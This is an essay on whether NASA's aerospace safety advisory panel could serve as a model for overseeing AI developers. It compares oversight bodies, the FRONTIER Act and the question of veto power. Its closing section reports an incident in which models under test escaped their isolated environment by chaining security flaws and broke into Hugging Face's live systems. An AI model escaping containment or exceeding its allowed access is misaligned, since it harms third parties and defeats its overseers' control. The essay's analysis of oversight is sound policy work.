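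Precourt also said that the panel had been told one lander would need 22 launches to supply its propellant. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on X that this was wrong and that the number would be six to eight. If, for illustration, each launch had a 98 percent chance of success, the chance of 22 in a row without a failure would be about 64 percent, compared with 89 percent for six launches and 85 percent for eight. SpaceX could replace a lost tanker, but stored propellant would boil away in the meantime. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the number was still unknown in early November and that the plan involved refueling in two separate orbits.

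The panel is poorly placed to settle the dispute. By its own account, its members do not normally carry out detailed technical analyses, so they depend on what NASA and its contractors tell them. SpaceX knows the design best but has the most to gain from a low figure. An independent calculation from SpaceX's test data would be more useful than either figure, but the panel would need NASA or someone else to do it.

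The day after the meeting, Isaacman said at Kennedy Space Center that NASA would not "delude ourselves into believing that more time, more money, and flying less" made its work safer, according to the prepared text reprinted in Cowing (2026), *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*. This doesn't address the panel's concerns, because Precourt had asked for a steady pace of missions and a detailed test plan for each objective, and the missing takeoff test would mean more flying. NASA also said it would wait for test results before choosing between the two landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). That is closer to what the panel wanted, though its value depends on which tests NASA requires. On November 4, NASA was still promoting its plans to speed up the program (Deal, 2026, *NASA Shares Plans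 to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon*).

None of these statements is a formal response to the recommendation, which the panel had only promised to open. When NASA does respond, Artemis IV should be a better test of the panel's influence than Artemis III was. A later landing date would be weak evidence of that influence, because the landers may be late anyway. But if NASA added an uncrewed takeoff from the moon, delay alone would not explain it, because NASA would be taking on extra work that its current schedule discourages and that the panel had publicly said was missing.

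## Applying the model to AI developers and agencies

No published proposal for AI oversight appears to use the panel as its template. Two recent papers come close. One draws on the Challenger disaster and the other on nuclear weapons plants, and they favor different American safety bodies.

### The nearest proposals

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies training the most capable AI models are prone to the drift that Vaughan described at NASA. They find the same problems in Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, a habit of treating past luck as proof of safety, bad news that never reached the people in charge, and overseers who had grown too close to the people they oversaw. They see all of these problems in AI companies, which write, run and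 enforce their own safety tests. They concede that they cannot prove the companies are drifting, because a company that revises its safety policy may be learning instead.

The paper calls for outside evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, take no money from the companies they evaluate, and publish what they find. It models them on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry. The NTSB is a slightly odd choice because it is best known for investigating crashes after they happen, and the paper ends by warning that a large AI failure may be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. On that reasoning, the panel is the better precedent because it inspects before accidents, even though the NTSB is much more independent.

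Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches people at every cognitive task. The paper uses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities, as the starting point for a supervisory board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department does not have to accept the board's recommendations, but it must respond to them and give the board access, two duties that NASA does not have toward its panel.

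Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes giving the AI board binding power over the training of large new models and their use inside the project. Technical teams would have to present evidence of safety at set checkpoints, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

Congress is considering a third design. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess their safety work. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill entered the House on July 23, 2026, and went to two committees. OpenAI supports the outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that similar audits in an earlier bill drew industry objections.

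*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill and that her original partner, Jay Obernolte, was not formally on the new version. Two stronger proposals now compete with it. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

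### How the designs compare

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It also includes Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram (Schuett, *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*).

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Publication | Duty to reply | Veto power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
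| NASA's panel | NASA's Administrator | NASA | NASA grants it; members cannot compel it | Annual report, public meetings | No | No |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | President and Senate | Congress | Guaranteed by law | Public recommendations | Yes | No |
| National Transportation Safety Board | President and Senate | Congress | Power to subpoena | Full findings | Yes, for the Transportation Department | No |
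| Independent verification organization | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Redacted report within 30 days | Yes, within 14 days | No, but it must refer imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first chairs, who helped choose the rest | Meta, through a trust | Mostly what Meta supplies | Public decisions | Yes, under the board's own rules | Only over content |

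The verification organization would have better access and get faster answers than NASA's panel, which cannot require a reply by any deadline. After the developer replied, the organization would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the planned fixes were adequate, and the developer would have to pass that opinion to the government.

The bill is weakest on appointments, because developers would choose and pay their own examiners, and an examiner that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill would require examiners to hold a license and sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether examiners were independent of the AI industry. NASA's Administrator similarly chooses the panel's members, but they serve long terms and do not depend on NASA for their living.

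Comparisons like this one can mislead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear safety, found that authors tend to recommend the oversight models in their own case studies. Anyone who has studied NASA's panel at length is likely to have a similar bias towards it.

### Boards without a law behind them

Google once appointed an outside council to advise it on advanced technology, but closed it a week after announcing it because of anger over two members. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety and security board that included the heads of several AI companies and could only advise. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. NASA's panel survived the resignation of every member in 2003 because Congress had established it by law.

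The federal office that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a similar weakness. The Washington Examiner reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the office and that Congress has not yet put it into law. A secretary who can create an office can also reshape it, or pressure its staff when a test result is inconvenient.

This office may be the best place to copy NASA's panel. It is a public agency with technical staff, and Congress has an interest in hearing about its problems from someone other than its leadership. A small panel set up by law could interview the testers in confidence, ask whether anyone had pressed them to soften a finding, and report the answer to Congress. Judging by the budget of NASA's panel, it would also be cheap.

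*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and intended to share the details only with a select group of companies. Security may justify keeping parts of the framework secret, but outsiders cannot judge it without reading it. If members of such a panel had clearances, they could at least tell Congress whether the framework was adequate.

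SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, the committees would fill a gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether they had board committees responsible for AI risk, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25 percent.

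### Where the analogy strains

NASA is one public agency, while frontier AI developers are competing private companies. An outsider who knows every company's methods is a commercial risk to all of them. But NASA's panel already reviews the work of Boeing and SpaceX, which compete for the same contracts and accept the reviews because NASA is their customer. An AI panel would need another way to make companies cooperate, such as the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses to give its verification organization access. Developers could still impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets.

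Competition weakens the analogy more when the advice is to slow down, because a company that listens may lose ground to one that doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it. NASA faced schedule pressure too, but it could postpone a shuttle flight without losing its passengers to a competitor. A single panel covering every developer could at least give them all the same advice, though it could not make them follow it.

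The pace of AI releases is a more practical problem. In an order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a panel met every 91 days and companies chose their release dates without regard to its calendar, a 30-day window would include a meeting about one time in three, while a 90-day window almost always would.

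Members of NASA's panel can gather facts between meetings, but a part-time panel would be poorly suited to deciding whether individual models should be released. It would do better to study practices that continue from one model to the next, such as how a company isolates its tests and how it treats staff who object. The FRONTIER Act leaves the faster work to verification organizations, which would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held.

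Members of an AI safety panel might not know enough to do the job. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so outsiders fall further behind developers every year. Experts are also harder to identify in AI risk than in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

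Some good questions need little specialist knowledge. In 1967, NASA's panel was asked whether safety staff had to approve engineering changes, a question that would suit an AI company just as well. But general questions have limits, as the panel's failure to spot the O-ring damage showed. To avoid similar failures, an AI panel would need technical staff or the power to order tests from an independent laboratory.

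The last difficulty is that NASA learned from disasters, and the first serious AI accident could be bad enough that nobody gets the chance to reform anything. Part of the answer may be to learn from small events as well, as airlines and their regulators do. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* explains that they use anonymous reports that carry no punishment and look for patterns that come before accidents. AI developers have small events too. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot's comment on a reporting system for AI incidents, proposes keeping the reports confidential and publishing the lessons, without letting the company involved be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

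Managers can explain warnings away, as NASA's did with the O-rings and the foam, so collecting warnings is not enough. A panel could ask for a written explanation whenever a company decided that a surprising result was acceptable. Comparing each explanation with the previous one would make it easier to see gradual drift in what the company accepts.

### Veto power

People who favor binding power argue that companies can easily ignore advice. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. They asked for enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for a board with a veto, but a board that can only advise would not satisfy them. The case for binding power is strongest for irreversible harm,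 such as a company losing control of a very capable model, because a correct warning that the company ignored would be of little use afterward.

NASA's panel missed the specific faults behind both shuttle accidents, so its record gives only limited support for veto power. A veto helps a board that has found a danger and cannot get anyone to act, but not one that has missed the danger. It may also make a board more likely to miss dangers, because engineers have a reason to be careful about what they tell someone who can cancel their project.

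A veto can also become less effective over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper in favor of external AI oversight, cites aviation as an industry that does not let manufacturers certify their own products. That is true on paper, but in the 737 MAX case, as Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. The FAA had the power to keep the plane on the ground but had come to trust Boeing too much to use it.

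Giving a board the power to block products could also affect who gets appointed to it. A president or company loses little by appointing a blunt critic to a board that can only advise. If the board can block a product worth billions of dollars, everyone with a stake in that product has a reason to fight over each seat. Whoever fills the seats may then care more about how candidates will vote than about what they know, which could make the board's advice worse.

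The argument that binding power drives out expertise is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Google's council had no veto and still collapsed over who was on it. A lack of power could also deter good people, who may not want to spend years writing recommendations that nobody has to follow. Comparing the two nuclear bodies could help test the argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only recommend, and presidents fill both in much the same way. If the argument is right, the commissioners should have noticeably weaker technical backgrounds than the board's members. The comparison would be imperfect, because only the board's law requires members to have expertise in nuclear safety.

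The FRONTIER Act separates the expert judgment of risk from the power to suspend a model. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer can challenge either in court. This arrangement gives politicians less reason to fight over who does the expert's job, and it leaves the decision with an official who has to defend it.

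The obvious danger is that the Secretary could receive a referral and do nothing. Congress would get a copy of every emergency order, and it should be told about every refusal too. The expert body would have no veto, but if it could tell Congress that the Secretary had declined its request for a suspension, it would be much harder to ignore than NASA's panel was in 1985.

### What a panel could have done about the Hugging Face incident

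In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment by combining several security flaws and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a report on the incident on August 26. One way to apply the model is to suppose that a panel with the powers of NASA's had been visiting OpenAI for a year before the incident.

Panel members could have seen how OpenAI isolated its tests, who approved them and who monitored them. They could have asked whether a model had ever gone further than its testers intended. They would probably not have found the security flaws, because NASA's panel does not normally do technical analysis at that level of detail. They might never have heard of the particular models if OpenAI had started testing them after the panel's last visit.

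The best warning would have been the Apollo 1 fire, which broke out in a rehearsal that nobody had classified as hazardous. A panel that remembered this could have advised OpenAI to treat tests of capable models as hazardous in themselves. That might mean having a separate team try to break out of the test environment first, and giving someone the authority to cut the connection during the test. OpenAI may already have been doing some of this. A recommendation this specific would still have been more likely to succeed than a general warning about complacency, judging by the success of NASA's panel with the shuttle's brakes.

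OpenAI could have rejected the panel's recommendation, or accepted it and acted slowly. NASA took years to act on the brakes. If the panel had made the recommendation in January, it would have had perhaps two more quarterly meetings to press the point before July. It seems the advice would more likely have limited the damage or sped up the response than prevented the escape.

Veto power over releases would not have helped, because these models were still in testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does cover development and internal use, but only for an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Officials could hardly have found such a risk in a test that everyone believed was contained. The bill's reporting rule fits the case better. It counts loss of control as a critical safety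 incident, which a developer would have to report to the government within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened.

The panel would have been most useful after the break-in. Its members could have read the internal records behind OpenAI's report, told the public whether the account was complete, and kept a numbered recommendation open until the company showed that it had fixed the problem. If OpenAI's test logs show that staff had recorded smaller escapes and explained them away, the members could have asked about those escapes before the break-in. If the July incident was the first, they would have had only a general worry, which is roughly what NASA's panel had before Challenger.
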